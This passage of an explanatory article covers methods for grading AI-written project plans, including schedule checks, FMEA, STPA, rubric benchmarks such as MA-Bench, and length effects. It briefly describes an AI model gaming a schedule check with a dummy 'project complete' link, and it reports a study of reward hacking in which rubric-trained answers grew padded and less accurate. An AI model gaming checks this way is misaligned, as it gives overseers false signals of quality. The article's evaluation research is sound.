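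| 9. Invalid dates | None | Passes |
| 10. Resources | Every task has people or money assigned | Fails |
| 11. Missed tasks | At most 5% later than the baseline | Needs progress data |
| 12. Critical path test | Delaying a critical task delays the finish equally | Passes |
| 13. Critical path length index | At least 0.95 | Passes: 1.00 |
| 14. Baseline execution index | At least 0.95 | Needs progress data |

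Check 1 finds the missing link from training. That missing link also distorts the plan's float, which is the difference between the latest and earliest dates on which a task can finish. Scheduling software treats a task without a successor as if only the end of the project depended on it, so training appears able to finish as late as week 7, with two weeks of float. With the correct link, it has one week. Check 12 misses the problem because it tests only tasks on the critical path. If a grader applied it to every task, a three-week delay to training would leave the switch-over in week 7, which would point to the missing link.

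Check 13 shows how little these measures reveal about contingency time. DCMA's *EVMS Program Analysis Pamphlet* (2012) defines the index as (critical path length + total float) / critical path length. The clinic's critical path is 35 working days with no float, so the index is 35/35, or 1.00, even though the plan has no buffer. If the nine-week mean replaces the likely durations, the path is 45 days and the float is −10, so the index falls to 35/45, or 0.78, and the plan fails. The result therefore depends on how realistic the durations are. GAO's *DOD Defense Contract Management Agency* notes that the DCMA does not ask for a risk analysis unless the contract requires one.

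The percentages suit schedules with thousands of tasks. In a plan with fewer than 20, a single faulty task exceeds 5%. Nasui and Winter object more broadly that most such guidelines became standards by decree rather than consensus. They also ask whether the metrics cover the right aspects of a schedule or just the ones that are easy to measure. The DCMA uses the thresholds as a starting point for analysis, not as a test of compliance. It has since developed a larger set of compliance metrics for contractors' management systems, which numbered 142 by 2022, according to slides from NDIA, a defense industry association.

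An AI model can also satisfy the logic check without fixing anything. If it links training to a new line called "project complete", every task has a successor, but the clinic can still switch over with untrained staff. The checks are good at finding careless plans, but they are much less useful when the planner is trying to pass them.

### Looking for failure points

To find problems such as corrupt records, someone has to ask how each task could go wrong, because these problems don't show up in the plan's durations and links. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the hospital teams used for vancomycin and gentamicin, does this step by step. The team usually scores each failure it finds from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

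For the clinic, corrupt records might score 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 252. Comparing old and new records before the switch-over could cut the detection score to 2 and the product to 72. A grader can then score a plan on whether it has a precaution, a check or a response for each failure on the finished list. If the team listed one failure for each of the clinic's four tasks, the plan would cover none of the four failures.

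The multiplication is the weakest part of the method. Scores of 3, 6 and 4 also make 72, and a frequent nuisance shouldn't rank equally with a rare event that harms a patient. The list of failures is more useful to a grader than the totals. (Weighting items by importance is a separate matter.)

FMEA also works best when a particular step breaks. Suppose the old supplier exports the records on Friday, exactly as agreed. Staff see patients on Saturday and write their notes in the old system, as they should, and the new system opens on Monday without Saturday's notes. Each party has done its job. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, looks for this sort of accident, in which the harm comes from how people and equipment act on one another. It has four steps, which might go like this for the clinic:

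1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be a patient harmed by a wrong prescription, and the hazard is doctors working from incomplete records.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The manager tells the old supplier to export and the staff to switch, and the new supplier reports on the copying.
3. Ask how each of these instructions could be unsafe.
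4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction, or cause people not to carry out a safe one.

Step 3 always asks the same four questions. For the instruction to switch over, the answers might be:

| The instruction is... | Result |
|---|---|
| not given | The old system's license runs out before anyone has moved |
| given when it is unsafe | Staff switch before anyone has checked the records |
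| too early, too late or out of order | Saturday's notes never reach the new system |
| carried out for too long or stopped too soon | Half the staff write in each system for a week |

A small system with 20 such instructions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios, according to Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Researchers have given this work to language models because it is a lot for a person to do.

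### How good model-written hazard lists are

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from the method's handbook, and asked it for 50 unsafe actions and 50 scenarios. Annotators who knew the method judged 39 of the unsafe actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful, 1 correct but useless and none incorrect. Earlier studies that the researchers review found at most about half of the models' output correct.

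The 98% for scenarios looks generous. The prompt also contained hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. The annotators accepted all 22, including one about a satellite failing to collect scientific data. A stricter reader would have questioned its relevance to wheel brakes. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen it in training.

More importantly, both figures measure precision, and a list of 50 sensible hazards can still omit the one that causes the accident. To measure recall, researchers need to compare the list with one that experts wrote independently.

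Raeisdanaei and colleagues did measure recall for a narrower task. They showed the model 75 pairs of one hazard and one loss, drawn from five systems in the handbook, and asked whether each pair belonged together. Recall was 100% for all five systems, and precision ranged from 50% for radiation therapy to 100%. Some of the apparent errors were gaps in the handbook. For example, the model connected "a nonpatient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation" with injury to a nonpatient, but the handbook did not. The results are encouraging for checking links between items already listed, but they don't show that a model would identify the hazards itself.

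*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. The researchers had models apply STPA to the researchers' own safety analysis tool and counted how many of 29 published safety principles appeared in the result. A pair of Claude models that included Opus 4.8 recovered 26 (90% recall), and a weaker pair recovered 15 (52%). But the researchers had written the principles themselves, and the tool's instructions contained them, so this is a much easier test than matching an outside expert's list.

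Plan graders could copy the way their software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe action. The model must either fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so a program can count missing answers by counting the blank slots.

Measured recall also depends on how the grader decides that two hazards are the same. Tetteh and colleagues compared hazard lists from different models by the share of words in common. A second method, which compares meanings, gave agreement 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of item. "Records corrupted during copying" and "data transfer damages patient files" describe the same hazard but share no words. A grader who matched by words would count this as an omission, making the model's recall look far worse than it was.

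Each of the two hospital teams identified only about 34% of the failures on the other's list. A model would therefore need to find only about a third of one team's list to match the other team. None of the experiments with models reports this comparison.

### The task that nobody listed

Suppose the clinic's manager now fixes everything these checks found. The switch-over waits for training, and all the links in the plan are sound. Every task has a named person and a response to its most obvious failure. The promised date moves to 10.4 weeks, with contingency time that matches the three-point calculation. But the plan still omits the old supplier's export, which could stretch the work to 12 weeks even if nothing else goes wrong.

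The missing export task also makes the other results less reliable. GAO warns that if activities are missing, nobody can be certain that the rest are in the right order, that the critical path is valid or that a risk analysis covers all the risk. The clinic simulation never draws a duration for the export, and an FMEA of the listed tasks has no row for it. Even the link recall of 0.6 depended on a list of required links that included the export, and that list could not have come from the plan alone.

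An audit can also miss a task because of its scope. The DCMA checks only that a contractor's schedule covers the work in its contract, while GAO wants all the work included, whoever does it. The clinic needs GAO's rule because the export is the old supplier's job, so a schedule from the new supplier could leave it out and still pass the DCMA's review.

People who know the work can fill some of these gaps. The simulation of the Las Vegas hospital included an activity for commissioning the building's systems that was not in the original schedule. STPA can also help, but only if the person drawing the diagram thinks to include the old supplier, because they may then ask what happens if nobody requests the data from it.

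A more mechanical approach is to list what every task needs and produces, as Chen and colleagues' benchmark does for its tools. "Copy the patient records" would need an exported file, and because no task in the clinic's plan produces one, a program could flag the gap. Someone still has to know that copying requires an exported file. The method would also fail to flag the missing record checks, because the clinic can technically switch over without comparing the old records with the new ones.

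## Scoring a plan against an expert-written list of required items

Anyone who has moved patient records before would immediately check whether a plan includes the old supplier's export. An expert-written list lets graders who have never seen a migration make the same check. The simplest version is a checklist, and the score is the plan's recall, meaning the share of listed items it includes.

SPIRIT, a guideline published in 2013, gives medical researchers a checklist of what the written plan for a clinical trial should contain. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) looked at 347 trial plans from 2016 and found that the median plan adequately covered 76% of the items.

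A plain checklist counts every item equally. If the clinic's list had an item for the old supplier's export and another for the length of the training course, a plan would lose the same number of points for missing either, although the first omission could delay the move by five weeks and the second might not delay it at all. Weighting the items lets the scorer deduct more for the more serious omission.

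### How MA-Bench works

The most detailed example for plans is MA-Bench, a military planning test that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026. For each of its ten fictional crises, planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, lists of available forces and the commander's guidance. A model reads the packet and writes a brief for the first stage of planning, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The brief covers twelve topics, including tasks, assumptions, risks, the information the commander still needs and upcoming decisions. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict, so the model also has to identify what is unknown.

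Each crisis has its own rubric of 74 to 170 items, 1,257 in all. Applied to the clinic, the six rules for writing an item look like this:

| Rule | Bad item | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | Trains staff and checks records | Two separate items |
| Yes or no | How good is the training? | Does the switch-over wait until training is complete? |
| Visible in the plan | The planner understands the data risks | The plan compares old and new records |
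| Has a source | Holds weekly meetings, because most projects do | Asks for the old supplier's export, as NHS England advises |
| Makes sense alone | Follows the guidance on exports | Copying waits for the old supplier's export |
| No duplicates | "Has a buffer" and "leaves spare time" | Only one of the two |

The rules also forbid items about prose quality, vague tests of completeness, and anything a model could satisfy by copying obvious text.

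Each item has to make sense on its own and include the correct answer, because the grader, a language model, never sees the packet. Some evidence suggests that the correct answer is the most important part of a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade exam answers with and without parts of the marking guide. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left the graders' agreement at about 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the grade doesn't depend on who grades. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.63. A plan has no official answer, so the items have to supply the facts one at a time.

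MA-Bench sorts its items into three tiers by how much reasoning they need. Suppose the clinic's manager attaches the old supplier's contract to the request:

- **Tier 1:** one document states the answer. The contract says that the old supplier needs five weeks' notice.
- **Tier 2:** the planner has to combine facts. Five weeks' notice, three weeks of copying and one week for the switch-over mean that the clinic can't finish before the end of week 9.
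- **Tier 3:** the planner has to infer something that no document contains. Someone must have the authority to postpone the switch-over, and must decide by a certain day.

The weights of 9, 5 and 2 go to items that the experts label critically important, important and slightly important. The mistakes that lose points, called wrong moves, include treating a moderately confident intelligence assessment as confirmed fact. A wrong move costs 5 points if the staff could recover from it and 9 if it is critical. The formula is:

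score = (points for required items met − points for wrong moves made) / points for all required items

A perfect brief scores 1, a blank page scores 0, and wrong moves can make a score negative. If a rubric had one item of each weight and one critical wrong move, a brief that met no items and made the wrong move would score −9/16, or −0.56. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't raise negative scores to zero, because that would hide the mistakes.

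A brief passes an item only if it clearly meets every part of the pass condition. If a condition has three parts and the brief meets only two, it gets no credit for that item.

### A weighted score for the clinic

Here is a ten-item rubric in the same style:

| Required item | Weight | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the patient records | 9 | Yes |
| Copying waits for the old supplier's export | 9 | No |
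| Compare old and new records before the switch-over | 9 | No |
| Train the staff | 5 | Yes |
| Copying waits for configuration | 5 | Yes |
| Switch-over waits for the end of training | 5 | No |
| Contingency time before the promised date | 5 | No |
| Give every task a duration | 2 | Yes |
| Run training alongside copying | 2 | Yes |
| Name the week of the switch-over | 2 | Yes |

The weights add up to 53. The rubric also has one wrong move, costing 5 points: promising a firm finish date before either supplier has confirmed its own dates. The clinic's plan does this. (It is a separate fault from the missing buffer, because a plan could call its dates provisional and still have no buffer.)

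plain recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60

weighted score = (9 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 5) / 53 = 20 / 53 = 0.38

Most of the gap comes from the weights. The plan has all three of the least important items but only one of the three most important, so before any penalty it earns 25 of 53 points, or 0.47. The penalty for the wrong move accounts for the remaining 0.09. With no wrong moves, a plan that met six of the ten items could score from 0.40 to 0.79, depending on which six.

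The weighted score can also be the same for plans with different gaps. A plan that met only three items, two worth 9 points and one worth 2, would score 20/53, just as the clinic's plan did. That plan would need many small additions, while the clinic's plan needs a few large ones and a more cautious promise. It is better to report recall, the weighted score and the number of wrong moves separately, along with the list of missing items.

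People will disagree about the weights. Someone who has been through a late migration might give contingency time 9 points instead of 5, which would lower the clinic's score to 20/57, or 0.35. These disagreements hardly matter when comparing models over hundreds of items. In MA-Bench, twenty models rank in almost the same order by weighted score as by the unweighted share of items they got right (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means identical order). Weights matter more to a manager with one plan, who needs to know what to fix first.

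### What the models left out

The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 followed with 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.514, while Gemma 4 31B came last with 0.302. The margin of error is about ±0.08, so the test can separate the strongest models from the weakest but can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

Muse Spark met 59% of the required items. Its overall score is slightly higher, at 62%, because a brief also gets credit for each wrong move it avoids. Wrong moves make up 157 of the 1,257 items, so a blank page would score 12%.

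Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the required items based on stated facts, 49% of those that needed several facts, and 33% of those that needed inferences. Every model showed this decline. The briefs also met 57% of the critically important items but only 38% of the important ones.

Results varied even more between parts of the brief:

| Part of the brief | Required items met |
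|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must and must not do | 72% |
| Higher command's mission and intent | 66% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Risks | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Decision points | 38% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% |

Briefs score lowest on the two forward-looking parts, decision points and information still needed. The clinic's plan, for example, doesn't give a day for deciding whether the switch-over can go ahead, or list the old supplier's notice period as something to find out. The word limit doesn't explain the low scores, because briefs that never reached it scored about as badly on these two parts (36% and 28%).

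The share of failures that were outright omissions varied little between models, from 54% to 66%. Stronger models leave out fewer items, but omission is still the main problem with their briefs.

Some of these omissions are missing links between topics the plan does cover. The rubric for one crisis, involving Cuba, includes an item on how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but never connected them. It also raised the question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but didn't tie that question to the decision it was meant to inform. The clinic's plan likewise includes training and the switch-over but doesn't connect them.

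Raising the reasoning effort did not fix this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high effort. No model's score changed by more than 0.08, and some scores fell.

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, and the grader counted everything after the cut as missing. The model scored 0.428 with those briefs and 0.510 without them. The lower score is the right one for choosing a model to do the job, though the higher score better measures how well the model plans.

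These results are more informative about failure points than about schedules, because a brief at this stage has no calendar. MA-Bench therefore doesn't test whether a model leaves enough contingency time or puts tasks in the right order, and the 62% shouldn't be read as a score for project plans.

### Long plans and generic risks

A longer plan has more chances to include items on the list. A model can easily add "key staff may leave" or "costs may rise", and if the grader only counts the listed items that are present, this padding can raise the score but can't lower it.

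Longer answers get higher scores. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to answer the same medical questions briefly, normally or in detail, and scored the answers with weighted criteria written by physicians. Scores rose by 0.058 for each extra 1,000 characters. This is a modest effect, because the answers were in Chinese, where 1,000 characters is several hundred words. Some of the increase was probably deserved, since a model asked for more detail may add things a doctor would want. When the researchers corrected ten models' scores for length, the ranking on real laboratory cases stayed the same and the ranking on simpler written cases changed slightly.

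Lin argues that longer exam answers score higher mostly because they cover more of what the examiners want. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. But writers whose answers were 2.3 times as long as others' did not score higher overall.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set a 3,000-word cap to limit the effect of length on scores. Without the cap, GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much and scored 0.078 higher, and GPT-5.4 wrote almost three times as much and scored 0.123 higher. These gains are less than half the difference between the best and worst models' scores.

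The researchers argue that the cap works because the correlation between length and score is 0.26 with it and 0.70 without it. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because they measured the length of the full drafts but the grader never saw anything past 3,000 words, so the extra text could not have earned points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, averaged more than 5,200 words, had the end of every brief cut off and came fourteenth. More reassuringly, the ranking stayed much the same without the cap (rank correlation 0.95), although Claude Opus 5 rose from third to first.

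The cap helps mainly by discouraging padding, since each generic risk uses up space that could have gone to a required item. Specific pass conditions also help. For example, "data may be lost" would not meet the clinic's item about comparing old and new records, however many times the plan repeated it.

Penalties for wrong moves help find models that include a lot but make serious mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had nearly the same weighted score (0.485 and 0.481), but GPT-6 Astra made 3.1 wrong moves per brief and Kimi K3 made 5.0, a difference that would matter to a commander. The penalties do little to discourage padding, because a harmless generic risk isn't on the list of wrong moves. They also have a small effect on the score. Models made the listed mistakes in a little over a quarter of the possible cases, which lowers the average brief's score by only about 0.04 with MA-Bench's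 weights.

Padding becomes a much bigger problem when developers train a model to score well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to earn rubric points on medical questions, then had three leading models compare its answers with those from before the training. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale without the rubric, the trained model's answers changed like this:

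| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The answers had grown longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were part of the cause, because about 90% of the weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding something. They didn't test this by changing the balance, and their judges were language models, which may be biased. But MA-Bench has nearly the same balance, with about 87% of its weight on things to include. Its packets and rubrics are now public, so developers could train on them, and a high score from a model trained that way would mean much less.

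Someone grading plans for the clinic could set a word limit and penalize padding, for example by taking 5 points off a plan that lists more than five risks without saying what anyone would do about them. The grader should also report precision. If the clinic's plan kept its six required items and added 30 generic risks, its recall would still be 60%, but its precision would be 6/36, or 17%.

### Does a higher score mean a better plan?

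A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that higher-scoring briefs are better. The crises in MA-Bench are fictional, so no one will carry out the plans. Trained military planners graded a sample of the models' briefs to check the grader but wrote none, because a human-written brief takes a team a week or more. Without human briefs, there is no way to tell whether a score of 0.574 is poor, normal or excellent.

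Human experts would not necessarily score close to 1. The two hospital teams found only about a third of each other's failure points, and a second group of military planners might also miss many items on a rubric they hadn't seen. Zhao and colleagues also have no expert scores for comparison, since no physicians took their test.

Their benchmark also shows that a rubric can score answers on something the user didn't ask for. Many criteria required an answer to state a medical rule and name the guideline behind it, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. Models earned 17% of the points for stating and sourcing rules, and 37% for applying the evidence to the patient. Some low scores therefore reflect a missing citation in an answer that was otherwise right. An item requiring the clinic's plan to cite NHS England would have the same defect unless the manager had asked for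 sources.

The clinical trials checklist allows a more direct test, because the trials took place. Speich and colleagues followed the 347 trials for about eight and a half years after ethics committees approved them. Of these, 108 stopped early, most often because too few patients joined. They then checked whether trials with more complete plans had turned out better, adjusting for the trial's size, its sponsor and a few other differences.

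For every additional ten percentage points of completeness, the odds that a trial's results remained unavailable were 29% lower. Completeness did not predict whether a trial stopped early for lack of patients (an odds ratio of 1.05, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 1.40). An earlier study with the same title, *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials*, found the same pattern, with odds ratios of 0.71 for trials that went unpublished and 0.98 for trials that ran out of patients.

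The most likely explanation is that well-organized teams both write complete plans and publish their results. Finding enough patients depends on whether the plan was realistic, but SPIRIT only checks whether the plan covers recruitment, so a plan with an unrealistic estimate can still satisfy it.

One item in the study, a projection of how quickly patients would join, is more closely tied to a cause of failure. Only 81 of the 347 plans included it. Those trials had lower odds of stopping for lack of patients, with an odds ratio of 0.61, but the plausible range ran from 0.28 to 1.36, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison still suggests a better way to test a rubric than correlating its total score with success, which is to check whether plans that include one item, such as contingency time, avoid the particular problem that item is meant to prevent. Only 49 trials stopped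 for lack of patients, so even this study was too small to settle the question for one item.

### Rating the whole plan instead

Another approach is to have experts mark the plan's overall quality. Medical educators have argued for decades about whether to score trainees with a checklist or an overall rating. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) challenged the use of checklists in practical exams. One plausible reason checklists miss expertise is that experienced doctors reach the answer in fewer steps and so skip items that a beginner covers. An experienced planner who leaves out obvious items could lose marks in the same way.

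*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and overall ratings across 144 assessments. The checklist was also unreliable, which would have lowered the correlation no matter what the checklist measured. Some other studies have found checklists about as good as overall ratings at telling senior trainees from junior ones. The usefulness of a checklist therefore seems to depend on how well it is made, and a poor one can be nearly useless.

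The best-known comparison of this kind for AI-written plans dates from 2023. In *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024) asked GPT-4 and 16 Finnish construction experts to list, analyze and control the risks of renovating a 1930s health center in Helsinki, part of which would stay open during the work. Nineteen reviewers each scored two human answers and GPT-4's, without knowing that one came from a machine. GPT-4's answer averaged 8.6 out of 10, and the human answers averaged 5.7.

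Reviewers praised GPT-4 for being comprehensive but criticized it for being generic. One thought the list would apply to any project, and another felt that the practical measures could get lost in so much text. Padding can therefore affect overall ratings too. The experts had other work to do, so they may have written less.

Seventeen of the eighteen reviewers who gave scores rated GPT-4's answer 7 or higher. The other gave it a 3, complaining that it missed critical risks, including the safety of people outside the site and whether the workspace would remain usable. Either the seventeen gave high marks to a plan with serious omissions, or this reviewer was wrong and a single rating is a poor guide to quality. One human answer received overall marks of 6, 3, 1 and 5 from four reviewers, which also suggests that one reviewer's rating can't be relied on alone.

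GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study used one answer to one case, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But a newer study found a similar contrast between breadth and fit. In *How generative AI supports novice project managers in creative reasoning*, Battistella (2026) randomly assigned engineering management students to list project risks with or without AI. Independent experts found the AI-assisted lists more structured and comprehensive, especially at identifying risks, but the students without AI paid more attention to the context and the people involved. This was a small pilot with beginners, and it measured people using AI rather than AI working alone.

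Ratings and rubrics have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. A rubric would have shown which of the Helsinki risks GPT-4 had missed, provided someone had listed them. A reviewer can notice that a plan is unrealistic or that nobody will read it, even if no rubric item covers either problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say their benchmark needs experts' overall ratings of the briefs.

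For plans like the clinic's, the study would be fairly cheap. Practice managers who had already moved their records could write a dozen plans and several models could write a dozen more, all with the same word limit. One group of experts would score the plans with the rubric, and another would rank them without seeing the rubric or knowing who wrote each plan. The plans the two groups disagreed about would be the useful ones. If the second group ranked the clinic's seven-week plan highly, the researchers could show them the missing export and ask whether they wanted to change their minds. If most did, they had overlooked a problem that the rubric covers. If they explained why the export didn't matter, that item would need a lower weight.

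## Building the reference list of required items

The clinic's plan received a weighted score of 0.38 against a list that included the old supplier's export. If the people who wrote the list had also forgotten the export, the same plan would have scored 20/44, or 0.45, and no one could have detected the mistake from the scores.

There are six common ways to find items for a list, and each tends to miss something different:

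| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Merge lists from several experts | Experts' time | Things the whole profession overlooks |
| Copy from professional standards | A few hours of reading | Anything peculiar to this job |
| Review finished projects | Finding and reading the records | Problems that precautions prevented |
| Extract items from a document | Small, if a model does it | Whatever the document leaves out |
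| Plant risks or remove facts | Preparing and checking clean material | Everything nobody planted or removed |
| Ask a model for a draft | Small | Things that models tend to forget |

### Merging experts' lists

Experts who write a list together tend to follow whoever speaks first, so it is better to have them write separately. A Delphi survey is one structured way to merge their lists. A coordinator combines the suggestions, the experts rate each one without meeting, and they rate them again after seeing the group's ratings.

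Researchers used this method for SPIRIT 2025, which replaced the 2013 checklist for clinical trial plans. They reviewed the literature, drew up possible changes and took suggestions from people who had written related guidelines. Over three rounds, 317 people rated the changes, and 30 experts then met to settle the list. They added two items, revised five, and deleted or merged another five, leaving 34 items.

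One new item is a description of how patients and the public will take part in designing, running and reporting the trial. A trial plan from 2014 shouldn't lose marks for omitting this, so graders need to know which edition of a list applied at the time.

Rating is good at removing weak items, but it can't add an item that nobody proposes. It can also remove too much. If the two hospital teams had kept only the failures both named, they would have discarded 66 of their 83. It is safer to combine the lists first and then ask each expert about the items they didn't think of.

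Few organizations could survey 317 people about one kind of plan. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 professional writing tasks, gives a more realistic idea of the work involved. Experts spent over 10 hours on the 26-item rubric for its task of summarizing a lawsuit from court documents. A list for the clinic would probably take less time, since two practice managers who had already moved their records could each write one in an hour or two.

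### Standards and finished projects

The easiest source to use is a published standard, such as NHS England's guide. But a general guide won't include details specific to this clinic, such as the fact that the tablet on its reception desk takes its appointments from the old system. Someone also has to resolve any inconsistencies in the standard, such as the guide's two deadlines for training, before the list can be used.

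Reviews of finished projects can reveal what experts forget, just as the hospitals' incident reports revealed omitted doses. To turn a review into list items, someone takes each documented cause of delay or harm and asks what in the plan would have prevented it. In the Ontario clinic's move, the causes included extracting the data and testing the transfers, so the items might be "allows time for the old supplier to extract the data" and "schedules at least one test transfer".

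This method tends to miss precautions that worked. If a practice compares its old and new records, finds nothing seriously wrong and goes live on time, a review of its delays won't mention the comparison. A list based only on reviews could therefore omit the most useful safeguards.

### Rubrics from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models extract rubrics for research plans from published papers. Since a paper describes finished work, this resembles a project review, but a model can do it thousands of times. The procedure had four steps:

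1. A model, Llama 4 Maverick, read a paper and described up to three new ideas in it.
2. For each idea, it described the problem the researchers had faced, without giving away their solution, and wrote 15 requirements for a good plan.
3. It summarized what the researchers had done, as a reference solution.
4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cut the 15 requirements to 10, removing weak and overlapping ones, and kept the best of the three problems.

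The resulting dataset, ResearchPlanGen, covers machine learning, medicine and eight quantitative subjects. The machine learning part has 6,872 problems for training and 685 for testing.

In one example, the problem is to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Five of the ten items repeat demands from the problem, such as full automation. The other five are unstated requirements, such as trying out a wide range of uses for each tool and knowing when to stop revising. One of these calls for a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, which looks more like the researchers' solution than something every good plan needs. The model was instructed to leave out minor details of the paper's solution, but with only one solution to work from, it can easily include one of the researchers' choices as a requirement.

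Goel and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B. The model wrote plans of up to 750 words without access to the rubrics, and a frozen copy of the original model used the rubrics to grade each plan. The reward was the share of rubric items the plan met.

To find out whether the plans had improved, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 of the test problems. Three experts looked at each problem, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in all.

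| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 73% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 44% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36% |

The average overall score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The trained model's plans left out less but were more complicated. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader, which was poor at judging cost and effort, caused the added complexity. The rubrics may also have contributed, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspected of the rubrics in their own training experiment.

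The same experts rated the rubric items from 1 to 5. They gave 84% of the items a 4 or 5, meaning that a good plan would probably or certainly need them. A plan scored on a typical ten-item rubric could therefore lose marks for leaving out one or two optional items.

The 84% measures precision. The experts were told to rate the ten rubric items and check both plans against them, but they weren't asked to name anything the rubric lacked. The 70% preference doesn't show that the rubric was complete either, since training on half of the important requirements could still improve a model's plans.

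Papers are probably poor sources for contingency time in particular. Researchers have to explain why their method worked, but they have little reason to report delays, such as three weeks spent waiting for a computer.

Goel and colleagues also had to make sure that the experts' opinions were their own. After catching someone using a language model in a pilot, they hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to reveal anyone who pasted the task into a model. One instruction was to include an odd phrase in the written justification. A much smaller project could have the same problem, because an expert who asks a model about a model-written list isn't an independent check.

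### An answer key for clinical notes

An existing document written by a professional may be an unreliable answer key, because it can contain errors and leave out required items. Before releasing their benchmark for AI-written clinical notes in August 2026, Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written about consultations, drawn from two public collections. All 98 disagreed with the consultation transcript in at least one way that could change the patient's understanding or treatment. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and the most common kind was a missing fact.

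These figures come from a single model applying a strict standard, and the notes in the first collection were intentionally brief. A more lenient reader would find fewer problems, but even a fraction of them would make an answer key unreliable. The clinic would run the same risk if it graded new plans against another practice's old plan.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their keys from the transcripts:

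1. A model listed the facts that a complete note should contain, without seeing any note. It had to support each fact with a short quotation.
2. Three separate model checks asked whether the transcript supported each fact, whether the facts mattered, and whether anything had come from outside the transcript.
3. The model corrected serious problems once. If any remained, the researchers normally dropped the list.
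4. A model separated the facts that a note would be deficient without from those that merely added context.

The first version of this procedure failed on 19 of 57 real recordings, partly because the model turned garbled speech into definite facts. It failed on 4 after the researchers rewrote the instructions, removed a misleading header from the transcripts and allowed themselves to delete some disputed items.

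One test of the method used invented consultations whose writers had already listed the required facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts and found 13 important ones that the writers had missed. But its lists were longer, averaging 42 facts per consultation compared with the writers' 24, so scoring against them would penalize sensibly brief notes. Keeping only the essential facts cut the average to between 25 and 33, depending on the source of the consultations.

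A recall of 99% is far better than the hospital teams achieved on each other's lists, but the model's task was easier because every fact it needed was in the transcript. The teams had to think of the failures themselves. A model could find the notice period in the old supplier's contract just as reliably, but the need to compare the old and new records won't be in the contract.

**Grading severity.** The researchers also wanted to know how much each fact mattered. Without a written guide, two models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). The guide that Fox and colleagues wrote has three grades, examples of each, and four steps to take in order:

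1. If the error could lead a clinician to act differently, it is critical.
2. If it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it materially weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A grader torn between two grades takes the lower one.

With the guide, kappa rose to 0.66. Some of that increase may come from other changes, because the first test used two generations of one model on 171 items and the second used models from different families on 683. When the researchers repeated the harder original design with the guide, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the guide probably accounts for most of the increase.

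Better agreement doesn't make the grades correct. The guide also made the models grade more severely, and one raised its share of critical grades from 51% to 64% on the same items. An independent clinician who applied the guide to findings from a related study gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other 3. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Removing facts and planting risks

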